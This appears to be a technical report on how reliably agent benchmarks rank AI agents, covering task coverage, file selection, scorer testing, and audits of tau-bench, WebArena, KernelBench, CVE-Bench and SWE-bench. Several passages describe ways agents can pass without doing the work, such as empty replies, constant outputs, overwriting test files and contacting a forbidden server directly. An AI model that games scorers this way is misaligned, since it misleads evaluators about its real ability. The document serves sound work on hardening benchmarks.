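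Rankings can also stay nearly the same when the weights within a task change. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, scores each task against a weighted list of criteria. Tripling the weight of one category of criteria at a time moved no model by more than one place.

Two rankings can correlate highly even when one entrant's rank changes a lot. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) ranks training datasets, not agents, by their average over 11 tasks, then repeats the ranking, leaving out one task at a time. The correlations with the full ranking range from 0.90 to 1.00, with a median of 1.00, but one dataset falls from fourth to seventh place when one task is left out. Evaluators should therefore publish each agent's highest and lowest rank alongside the correlation.

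Resampling tests how much the ranking depends on which tasks were chosen within each category. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a test of game development with 77 tasks, redrew its tasks 100,000 times, keeping the number from each category fixed. The same agents stayed near the top, but their order relative to each other was not stable.

If the order changes under reasonable weights, the evaluator can publish the scores for each group and let readers apply their own weights. An airline with few disputes could then choose A, and one with many could choose B.

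### Mapping tasks to occupations

None of these tests can reveal a group that is missing from the corpus. To find one, the evaluator needs a list of the work that was drawn up without looking at the tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) built two such lists from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. One divides work by domain into 23 job families, such as management and legal work, and then into occupations and their duties. The other divides it by skill, down to 41 activities such as "getting information".

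Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the text of benchmark tasks and asked it to name every category each task belongs to. Coverage is the share of all categories that at least one task belongs to. Across 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, coverage was 56.5% for domains and 85.4% for skills. Skills are easier to cover because a single task can involve several of them while staying within one occupation.

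Mapping every task would have been expensive, and many benchmarks contain hundreds of similar ones, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches barely raised coverage. They mapped 10,288 tasks, including only 300 of the 16,833 in the office-software benchmark WorkArena. When they repeated the procedure with the tasks in other orders, the stopping points and coverage were similar. On 90 tasks, agreement between two human annotators and the model was about 90% for both lists.

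This sampling method usually finds common categories but can miss rare ones. A category that occurs in one task in a thousand has roughly a three-in-four chance of being absent from a random sample of 300. The true coverage of the largest benchmarks may therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

The more serious limit is that the measure counts a job family in full as soon as one task maps to it. This follows from the domain figures, which are all multiples of 1/23 (56.5% is 13 of the 23 families). Legal work received 0.3% of the mapped examples and management 1.4%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% of legal work and 88% of management work is digital. Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment.

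A corpus can therefore include a category without measuring it well. If it contains one legal task, each agent scores either 0% or 100% on law in a single run, and the result is little evidence of which agent is better at legal work. That task also has almost no effect on the overall average. A larger set of legal tasks may still be too simple to represent the work. Wang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the benchmark tasks require only one skill, whereas real jobs usually combine several.

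Adding tasks does not necessarily broaden coverage. ColBench, a benchmark of collaborative programming and design, has 20,020 tasks and covers 10 of the 23 families, while GDPval, which has 220 tasks written by professionals, covers 11. A useful coverage table would list each group's number of tasks, weight in the average and share of the population. The evaluator could then see which included groups have too few tasks to rank agents.

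### Coverage by sequences of tool calls

Occupations are too coarse for checking the variety of tasks in a benchmark that covers one kind of work. All the airline tasks in τ-bench belong to customer service, but fifty tasks that each require changing one flight would test much less than fifty that combine searches, cancellations and upgrades. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) measures this variety from the sequence of tools in each task's reference solution.

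One of their measures is the share of distinct subsequences. Take three tasks with the following solutions:

- look up, search, update
- look up, search, update
- look up, cancel

These contain five pairs of neighbouring steps, of which three are distinct, so the share is 0.6. If the second task ended in a new booking instead of an update, four of the five pairs would be distinct and the share would be 0.8. Keren and colleagues average this share over subsequences of two to six steps.

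They also measure the distance between two sequences by the edits needed to turn one into the other. Replacing a tool with one that does nearly the same job adds 0.33 to the distance. Replacing it with a less similar tool adds 0.66 if both tools write to the database or both only read from it. Any other replacement, insertion or deletion adds 1. For example, changing "look up, search, update" into "look up, cancel" means deleting the search and replacing one write with another, so the distance is 1.66. A larger average distance means the tasks require more varied procedures.

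Benchmark authors usually write a story first and then work out the tool calls, so the variety of tool sequences depends on the stories they think of. Keren and colleagues start with the tool calls instead. Their program samples tool sequences, and a language model judges whether each could occur in a realistic case. From these judgements, the program learns which steps plausibly follow one another. It then groups 2,000 candidate sequences into clusters and selects a central sequence from each. A language model writes a customer request and database records to fit each selected sequence. An agent then checks that the task can be solved, given the correct calls in shuffled order with some details missing.

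The new tasks extended the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench. The average edit distance rose by up to 124% and the share of distinct subsequences by up to 111%. Scores fell for nearly every agent. The table shows success rates in per cent on the airline tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash also simulating the customer.

| Agent | Original tasks, corrected | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 64 |
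| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 49 |
| Qwen-32B | 50 | 13 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49 | 41 |

Gemini 3 Flash dropped from a tie for first place to fourth. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash came first on both sets, although Claude was not in that comparison. The change in order therefore depends partly on which model plays the customer.

It is also unclear how much of the change comes from coverage, because Keren and colleagues deliberately made the new tasks harder. They had Gemini 3 Pro make the customers vaguer and less cooperative and add misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. In a test with two agents, this step alone lowered success rates by 36% to 55%. Gemini 3 Flash's airline score fell by 53%, so the added difficulty could account for most of the drop. Running all the agents on the varied tasks as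 they were before this step would separate the effect of coverage from that of difficulty. Google's models also wrote and checked the tasks and made them harder, which might help or hurt Google's agents.

Even without this problem, a varied set of tasks is not necessarily representative, because each cluster supplies one task however often customers make that kind of request. An airline that wanted to know which agent would serve its customers best would still have to weight each cluster by how common its requests are.

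### Files and reference reports

Two evaluators can choose the same task and still set agents different work by providing different files. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured the effect of file selection. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real company, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events there. In one condition, an agent received everything the employee in that job could see, often hundreds of files. In the other, it received only the files one of the experts had picked for the task, typically nine. Three agents did 192 runs in total, scored against 72 criteria.

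When experts selected the files, the agents met 76.7% of the criteria, compared with 68.0% when they had all the files, a difference of 8.7 points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). The agents did better mainly because they found the evidence they needed more often, in 90.4% of cases instead of 72.8%. When they found it, they succeeded about equally often in both conditions. By selecting the files, the experts had removed much of the searching from the task.

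| Agent | All files the employee could see | Files an expert selected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3 | 78.1 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7 | 66.7 | 7.0 |

The order is the same in both columns, but Claude's lead over Grok shrinks from 14.2 to 7.7 points. Grok gained 6.5 points more than Claude, enough to reverse the order of two agents that started less than 6.5 points apart. In three of the eight tasks, a different agent came first. Hua and Lian also recalculated the average effect with each task removed in turn, and it stayed between 6.4 and 11.8 points. The study used only eight tasks, all from one company, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

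Switching from one expert's selection of files to the other's also changed the success rate on a task by 6.6 points on average, even though the two selections overlapped heavily. An evaluator can test for this by asking a second expert to select the files for a sample of tasks and rerunning the agents with those files.

Evaluators make a similar choice when the task is to write a report and they take the scoring criteria from an expert's report on the same subject. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and collected the analytical questions that recur within each type. A single expert report typically addressed only 54% of the questions for its type.

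They then scored ten research agents using only the questions that appeared in one, three or ten randomly chosen expert reports per type, and compared each ranking with the ranking from the full set. Using fewer questions will change a ranking somewhat, whichever questions are used, so they also drew the same number of questions at random for comparison.

| Expert reports per type | Questions covered | Kendall's τ with full ranking | Same number of random questions |
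|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.69 means that about seven pairs changed order. The top-ranked agent changed in 24% of the draws with one report per type, compared with 7% of the draws with random questions. The questions in one report therefore rank agents less reliably than the same number of randomly selected questions, because they reflect what one analyst chose to discuss.

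This instability arises partly because the agents' scores were so close, with those ranked third to seventh on the full set within 1.5 points of each other. The full set only collects what analysts usually write about, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a ranking is right. Still, the result gives evaluators a reason to combine several reference reports, though the number needed may differ in other fields.

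### Whether the order holds on unseen tasks

Anyone who uses a leaderboard to choose an agent assumes that the order will hold for tasks outside it. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, call the correlation between the ranks on the benchmark and the ranks on other tasks *predictive validity*. For $n$ agents without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

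where $d_i$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks. If five agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on new tasks, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. As with Kendall's τ, 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

Patel and colleagues propose three tests, in increasing order of difficulty:

- Hold back a random part of each task group, rank the agents on the rest and compare the two orders.
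- Hold back an entire group, for example by ranking agents on maintenance tasks for chillers and then testing them on pumps.
- Reword the tasks without changing what they require, by renaming equipment, expressing dates differently or adding irrelevant details.

Passing the test with a random split is weak evidence, because the two halves have the same authors and the same gaps. Subsampling has the same limit. Hardy and colleagues drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random and got nearly the same order as on their full leaderboard, but they explicitly do not treat this agreement as evidence that the ranking is valid.

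The harder tests can change scores substantially. Patel and colleagues cite an industrial benchmark on which completion fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were phrased as a machine operator might phrase them. The order of the agents would change only if some agents' scores fell more than others'. They also cite a comparison of six varied benchmarks whose rank correlations with one another ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

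Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by predictive validity instead of average score. Predictive validity is a correlation calculated for a whole ranking, so it can't determine which agent should come first. They therefore suggest a formula that subtracts penalties for unstable ranks and uneven results from each agent's average score. They have not set the formula's weights or tested it. For now, the correlation is more useful for checking a benchmark than for ranking agents.

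There is also evidence that rankings carry over better than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used subsets of tasks from eight benchmarks to predict results on the full benchmarks for 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. For new scaffolds and later agents, score predictions became much worse, but predictions of the order remained accurate. Ndzomga recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This saves money, but it can exclude a whole kind of work if its tasks are very easy or very hard. The study also predicted results only within the same benchmarks, so it does not show that the order would hold for a different kind of work.

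### What the 149-team contest shows

In the industrial maintenance contest, teams first competed on public leaderboards, and the organisers then tested selected entries on hidden tasks. In the execution track, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13. Patel and colleagues' position paper cites this as a sign that leaderboard rankings do not transfer.

The contest had 149 registered teams, but most never produced a scored agent. The correlation uses the 13 execution-track entries that have both scores. The 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the data fit a moderate positive relation as well as a negative one. The position paper therefore calls the result "suggestive only". Patel and colleagues go too far when they conclude in the contest retrospective that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. In the planning track, with 20 entries,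 the correlation was 0.69, although an appendix gives 0.62.

The scores were also very coarse. Each phase had 11 tasks that an entry either passed or failed, so one task was worth about nine points, and the 13 execution entries had only five different public scores. The public leader passed three fewer tasks in the hidden phase, which lowered its score from 72.73 to 45.45.

Such a test can order entrants only if they differ a great deal, and these probably did not. Every team had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B. In the execution track, teams could change only the code that ran the workflow. If an entrant's true success rate is around 55% and the tasks are independent, chance alone gives an 11-task score a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the entrants' true success rates have a standard deviation of $s$ points, the expected correlation between two such phases is roughly

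$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 15^2}.$$

The expected value is 0.10 for $s = 5$, 0.50 for $s = 15$ and 0.80 for $s = 30$. With 13 entrants, an observed value of −0.13 is not surprising if the expected value is 0.10.

Teams could submit up to 50 times, and the organisers took each team's best public result. This adds to the problem because the best of many results is partly due to luck, and some of that luck disappears in the hidden phase. Losing it may have contributed to the 11.3-point fall in the average planning score. The average execution score fell by only 1.4 points, so luck did not noticeably inflate those scores.

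The hidden tasks closely resembled the public ones, so they were not a hard test of transfer either. For example, one public task asked for a machine's events in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart asked for those in the first week of that month. The pairs averaged 0.83 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. If the public scores did not predict success on tasks this similar, noise is a more likely explanation than a failure to generalise to new work. The contest shows that 11 tasks were too few to rank these execution entries reliably, but it can't show how well agent rankings transfer in general or whether teams that had trained on benchmark answers would lose their lead.

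A better test would need more tasks in each phase and a separate analysis of closely matched agents. When agents vary widely in ability, a ranking can seem more predictive of the top places than it is. If ten agents keep their places on new tasks except that the first and third swap, the rank correlation is still 0.95, but a buyer who chose the original winner would have the third-best agent.

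## Testing a programmed scorer with known right and wrong answers

Before running any agent, the evaluator can test a programmed scorer, like any other software, by giving it runs whose correct verdict is known. For the flight change to 27 May, which costs the customer $60, five such runs cover the most common faults.

| Run | Correct verdict | In the flight change | Fault if the verdict is wrong |
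|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | Return on 27 May, "$60" in the reply | Broken environment or wrong answer key |
| Nothing at all | Fail | Empty reply, unchanged database | The starting state already meets the criterion |
| Every possible answer | Fail | Right flight, and a reply listing every amount from $1 to $1,000 | The text search ignores what surrounds the match |
| A correct solution in another form | Pass | One extra lookup, and "sixty dollars" | The scorer accepts only one form |
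| A plausible wrong solution | Fail | Return on 28 May, or right flight and "$160" | The check is too loose |

Besides misjudging "$160" and "sixty dollars", a search for "60" also accepts the list of amounts.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derived such runs automatically from the reference solutions of τ²-bench. Leaving out one step, or changing one argument to a neighbouring value, gives a plausible wrong solution. Adding a harmless lookup gives a correct variant. Whenever the scorer's verdict differed from the intended one, a person decided whether the scorer or the test run was wrong. The researchers also deleted checks from the scorer one at a time, because the test runs are too weak if none of them exposes a missing check.

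On 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks, the scorer gave the right verdict on every run. On another 33, it accepted at least one wrong solution and caught only 53% of the wrong solutions on average. The other 24 were airline tasks in which the correct response leaves the database unchanged, and on 23 of these an agent that did nothing got full marks. τ²-bench can also check whether an agent made the expected tool calls, but these tasks don't use that check. Requiring the agent to look up the booking would be enough to fail one that did nothing.

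A task's reference solution can fail because of the evaluator's own set-up. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The solutions failed on 22 tasks, ten more tasks produced no verdict, and one task's environment did not build. The researchers attributed these problems to their environment and excluded all 33 tasks. An evaluator who skipped this check would have recorded many of them as failures by the agents.

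### Faults of unit tests, end-state comparison and text matching

Unit tests run code on a few prepared inputs, so code that fails only on other inputs will pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to pass a database password through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but the original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Therefore, 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they fail if the password is a number.

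Random inputs don't necessarily expose a program that skips the required computation. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, compares the output of the agent's program with that of a reference program on random numbers. One task involves relu(x − 2), which is zero for every input below 2. If all the random numbers are between 0 and 1, a program that always returns zero will pass. Another task involves the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into shares that add up to 1. The mean is therefore 1/n for any input, and a program that returns this constant is correct without computing the softmax. Changing the inputs can't expose this shortcut, so the task has to change.

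Comparing end states gives the wrong result when the expected state disappears after the agent succeeds. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, asks agents to draft an email to a shop through its contact form. The scorer checks the form for the text. As *AgentOccam* (2024) points out, the instruction doesn't say whether to send the email, and capable agents usually do. Sending it empties the form, so the scorer marks the task as failed.

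A scorer that matches text can count a word that appears for an unrelated reason. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real security holes in web applications. An agent can show that it has access to a database, without damaging it, by making it pause with the command SLEEP. Searching the database log for that word would detect the command, but a talk on the benchmark, *CVE-Bench*, notes that it would also match a failed login by a user called "sleep".

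Exact matching causes the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. *AgentOccam* describes WebArena tasks in which agents failed for correcting a typo or giving a name in full. Loose checks are more common in WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 tasks that only require the answer to include certain text and 45 that require an exact match.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew on faults like these to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They started from 17 benchmarks that eight AI companies had used in model releases between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They combined good practice from these benchmarks with published reports of faults, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience. The checklist has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary on the group's blog. The items cover the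 tasks, the scoring of outcomes and what benchmark builders should report.

They then scored ten benchmarks by the share of applicable items each one satisfied. The percentages below are from the project's page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, and the last column gives the effects they measured.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Outcome validity | Task validity | Measured effect |
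|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning contests | 100 | 90 | None given |
| Cybench | Security puzzles | 100 | 100 | None given |
| GAIA | General questions | 100 | 60 | None given |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 | Doing nothing passes 38% of airline tasks |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 66.7 | 80 | One agent 28 points too low on browser tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 50 | 80 | Overwriting the tests scores 100% |
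| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 50 | 100 | Effect taken from UTBoost, described below |
| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 60 | None given |
| WebArena | Website tasks | 50 | 40 | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench | Graphics-processor code | 0 | 80 | Correct programs overestimated by 31 points |

Seven of the ten benchmarks lost points for outcome validity, seven lost points for task validity, and none met every reporting item. But the checklist scores are a poor measure of the size of a fault, because every item counts equally. WebArena has a lower total than τ-bench, yet its measured error is much smaller. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench as their main example of a task-validity failure, but it has a perfect score for task validity because they deducted the points under outcome validity. An evaluator therefore still has to run the five tests, whatever the checklist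 score.

On τ-bench, an agent that returns an empty message passes the tasks where it should refuse the request, which make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* compares the 38% with 35% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. An agent that prints the whole database passes 40% of the airline tasks, but almost all of those are tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing. These figures don't measure how much real agents' scores are inflated, because an agent that looks up the ticket and correctly refuses deserves its pass.

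WebArena's errors come partly from text matching that ignores irrelevant additions and partly from a model-based judge. One task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive.

For KernelBench, Zhu and colleagues asked the model o3-mini to find flaws in a sample of programs and write tests for them. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on programs from an earlier study. The 31-point figure therefore applies to that study's programs and might differ for other agents.

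OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated the agent's performance. Changes to live websites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks, in one case because the scorer looked for a page element that no longer existed. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the reported error of 28 percentage points would mean that the agent had done all 13 broken tasks correctly. Evaluators who use live websites need to rerun the reference solutions before each new comparison.

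None of the five tests would find the fault in SWE-Lancer. Its test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace them without the password, for example with a test that always passes. Evaluators should keep the test files where the agent can't reach them, and try to tamper with them before releasing the benchmark.

### Repairing CVE-Bench

The group also applied the checklist to its own CVE-Bench. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main repairs. In the first, the problem was that agents could put the SLEEP command in a part of a query that the database never executed, so the word appeared in the log although the attack had not worked. The new scorer requires agents to extract data from a particular column. This repair affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5 points.

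The second concerned attacks that make a web application contact a forbidden server. The scorer checked only whether anything had contacted the server. In a trial, an agent using GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept succeeding at a complicated task of this kind. The researchers looked at its runs and found that it had contacted the server directly. They now block all traffic except the application's. This change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10 points. Both figures are the largest falls for any agent, not averages.

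The GPT-4o case suggests adding an easy check to the five tests. If a weak agent keeps passing a hard task in a trial, someone should read its runs before the ranking starts.

### Generating tests that catch wrong patches

Testing a scorer with simple wrong solutions can miss its subtle faults. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of wrong patch on 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified: an empty patch and, where they could build one, the reference patch with one added line removed. On 138 of the tasks, the official tests rejected these patches every time. But many wrong patches by agents handle the main case and fail only on unusual ones. To catch these, researchers look for inputs on which a suspect patch and the reference patch behave differently.

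*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and stopped with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. In the original test, values were missing from both lists in the same rows, so the lengths matched and the patch passed. In a new test with values missing only from x, the reference patch worked but the agent's patch stopped with an error.

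UTBoost automates the search for such cases. GPT-4o reads the problem description and the original tests, picks the files, functions and lines where a test would be useful, and writes new tests. The researchers run these on both patches. If the results differ, two people decide whether the original tests were inadequate. Model fees were about $1.60 per task, and running the tests took 300 hours.

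They also repaired the program that reads test results from log files, because it sometimes treated a comment as a test name. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are subsets of SWE-bench, and developers had already screened the tasks in Verified on OpenAI's behalf.

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong patches found with new tests | 170 | 92 |
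| Wrong patches found by reading logs correctly | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches found in total, some by both methods | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 (41%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |

Most rank changes on Lite were small. The first six agents kept their places, and no agent moved more than three positions. The percentages are high partly because the scores were close.

UTBoost can test a task only if some agent has already produced a passing patch for it. SWE-ABS creates its own wrong patches. In its first stage, GPT-5 writes extra tests and removes requirements that only the reference patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

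In the second stage, a language model alters the reference patch so that it is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests. Three models vote on whether each altered patch is relevant to the problem and whether it is still correct. The system writes a test to reject any wrong patch that passes, and loosens any test that rejects a correct patch.

Yu and colleagues applied this to patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed (19.8%) and exposed at least one wrong patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. On the same patches, the UTBoost tests exposed wrong patches on only 10 tasks, although UTBoost had reported 26 for an earlier group of agents. Much of the gain came from having GPT-5 write more tests, which exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Tracing the code raised the number to 198, and the altered patches raised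 it to 251.

The tests in SWE-bench Pro were no better than those in SWE-bench Verified, although the benchmark is harder. The best agent solved 45.9% of tasks on Pro and 78.8% on Verified. SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on Verified.

### When scorer errors change the order

Let $p$ be an agent's true success rate, $a$ the share of its wrong runs that pass and $b$ the share of its correct runs that fail. Its measured success rate is

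$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)p.$$

If the error rates $a$ and $b$ are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, the expected order of the agents doesn't change, but every expected gap between their scores is multiplied by $1-a-b$. Zhu and colleagues use an error rate of 11.65% in a worked example on BIRD, whose tasks require database queries. If that rate applies equally to correct and wrong answers, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.7, and the evaluator needs about 1.7 times as many tasks to detect it with the same confidence.

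The order can reverse if the error rates differ between agents, as with the two leading agents in the SWE-ABS study. In the last two columns, the strengthened tests are taken as correct.

| Agent | Original score | Strengthened score | False passes, share of all tasks | False passes, share of wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 16.6 | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 35% |

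TRAE scored 1.4 points higher than live-SWE-agent on the original tests but 3.2 points lower on the strengthened tests. The difference arose because false passes on the original tests added 4.6 points more to TRAE's score than to live-SWE-agent's. If the original tests had passed 35% of each agent's wrong patches, TRAE would have scored about 75% on them and remained behind live-SWE-agent. Strengthening the tests moved live-SWE-agent to first place and TRAE to fifth.

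In the UTBoost data, a smaller difference in scoring errors was enough to create a lead. Amazon's coding agent led one called devlo by 55.0% to 54.2% on Verified, but seven of the Amazon agent's passing patches were wrong, compared with three of devlo's. After correction, both scored 53.6%.

The scorer's error rate can also depend on the agent's habits. An agent that gives up or crashes gets credit for the τ-bench requests it should have refused, while an agent that sends the WebArena email loses credit because it was helpful. Running more tasks of the same kind would not remove either bias.

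### Valid solutions that stricter scorers reject

Each new check can also reject correct work. When Yu and colleagues inspected the SWE-ABS tests by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that demanded details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before calculating their main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of those that had passed, so the finding that the original tests were weak doesn't depend on the corrections.

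Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. The Django task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that are numbers. A maintainer could reasonably want the code to handle them, but rejecting an agent's code for not doing so may be unfair, since nobody asked for it. The evaluator should decide whether the task description implies the requirement before adding the test, and reword the description if it doesn't.

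Scorers written entirely by a language model are often too strict. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes a scorer for a task without seeing the reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, its scorers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official scorers more often made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong solutions.

A strict check can also penalise a whole type of agent. WebArena Verified, a corrected version of WebArena, confirms some actions by checking for a particular network request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that works through the websites' programming interfaces instead. Baya can publish the forum post that a task requires, but it is marked as failing because it never sends that request. For such tasks, its developers went back to scorers that check the outcome. The stricter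 check would be reasonable in a ranking of agents that operate a browser, but not in one presented as measuring whether agents get the work done.

People can correct runs that the scorer wrongly failed, but reviewing only one kind of verdict biases the scores. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers check every failed run and change it to a success if the website's state or other evidence proves that the agent did the task. They don't accept the agent's own claims as proof. This review covers only failures, so it can raise scores but not lower them, and false passes remain. To estimate both kinds of error, an evaluator also needs to review a sample of the passes.

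### Benchmarks with repaired versions

Several groups have repaired τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking rules and customers who asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had several, and released a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and its *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ³-bench with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of which came from outside audits.

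That release also added the banking tasks that Zhang and colleagues later tested, so their finding that an empty run passes 23 airline tasks appears to apply to the corrected version.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that WebArena Verified uses audited tasks and reference answers, and scorers that give the same verdict each time. CVE-Bench 2.0 and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro are also available. UTBoost and SWE-ABS each provide stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so a leaderboard should state the task and scorer versions and rescore older agents before listing them beside new ones.

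## Auditing tasks after agents have run them

Prepared right and wrong answers reveal only the faults someone thought to test for. Once agents have attempted the tasks, the evaluator can also look at what they did and check the verdicts on both passed and failed runs.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 airline requests, and the scorer passes 120 and fails 80. Reviewers draw 40 runs at random from each group and find 4 false passes and 8 false fails, or 10% and 20% of the runs they checked. Across all 200 runs, that would make about 12 false passes and 16 false fails, so the corrected success rate is

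$$\frac{120 - 12 + 16}{200} = 62\%.$$

Checking only the failures would have raised the agent's score from 60% to 68%, and checking only the passes would have lowered it to 54%. Correcting both kinds of error changes the score only to 62% because they nearly cancel, even though 14% of the verdicts are wrong. The errors might not cancel for another agent.

The share of recorded failures that are scoring errors also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a scorer never passes incorrect work but fails a tenth of all correct work. An agent that does 50 of 100 tasks correctly will have 55 recorded failures, of which 5 (9%) are scoring errors. An agent that does 90 correctly will have 19, of which 9 (47%) are scoring errors. Evaluators therefore need to sample failures from every agent they compare, and should expect a larger share of failures to be scoring errors as agents improve.

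Because reviewers are expensive, many audits concentrate on suspicious tasks, such as those that strong agents keep failing. Reviewing these tasks finds more faults per hour of work, but the error rate applies only to the tasks selected.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that the developers of open-source projects have already fixed, and agents can't see the tests that decide whether their patches work. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of these tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

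OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks. These were the tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

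- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that a correct solution doesn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

One task with overly specific tests comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, and the agent had to make the diagrams show the types that programmers had declared. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name, which the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails the task because the tests stop with an import error.

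A task from the mathematics library SymPy has the other common fault. The developers fixed three problems with one function at the same time, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The figure of 59.4% is easy to misread as the error rate of the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, and

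$$\frac{82}{500} \approx 16\%.$$

That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated earlier. But the 16% figure assumes that the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit are all sound, so it is not the rate for the whole benchmark either. Engineers could estimate how many of those tasks are faulty by reviewing a random sample. If they reviewed 50 and found 5 faulty, the estimate for the 362 would be 36, and the total would be 118 tasks, or 24%. With such a small sample, the 95% interval for the total would run from about 20% to 32%.

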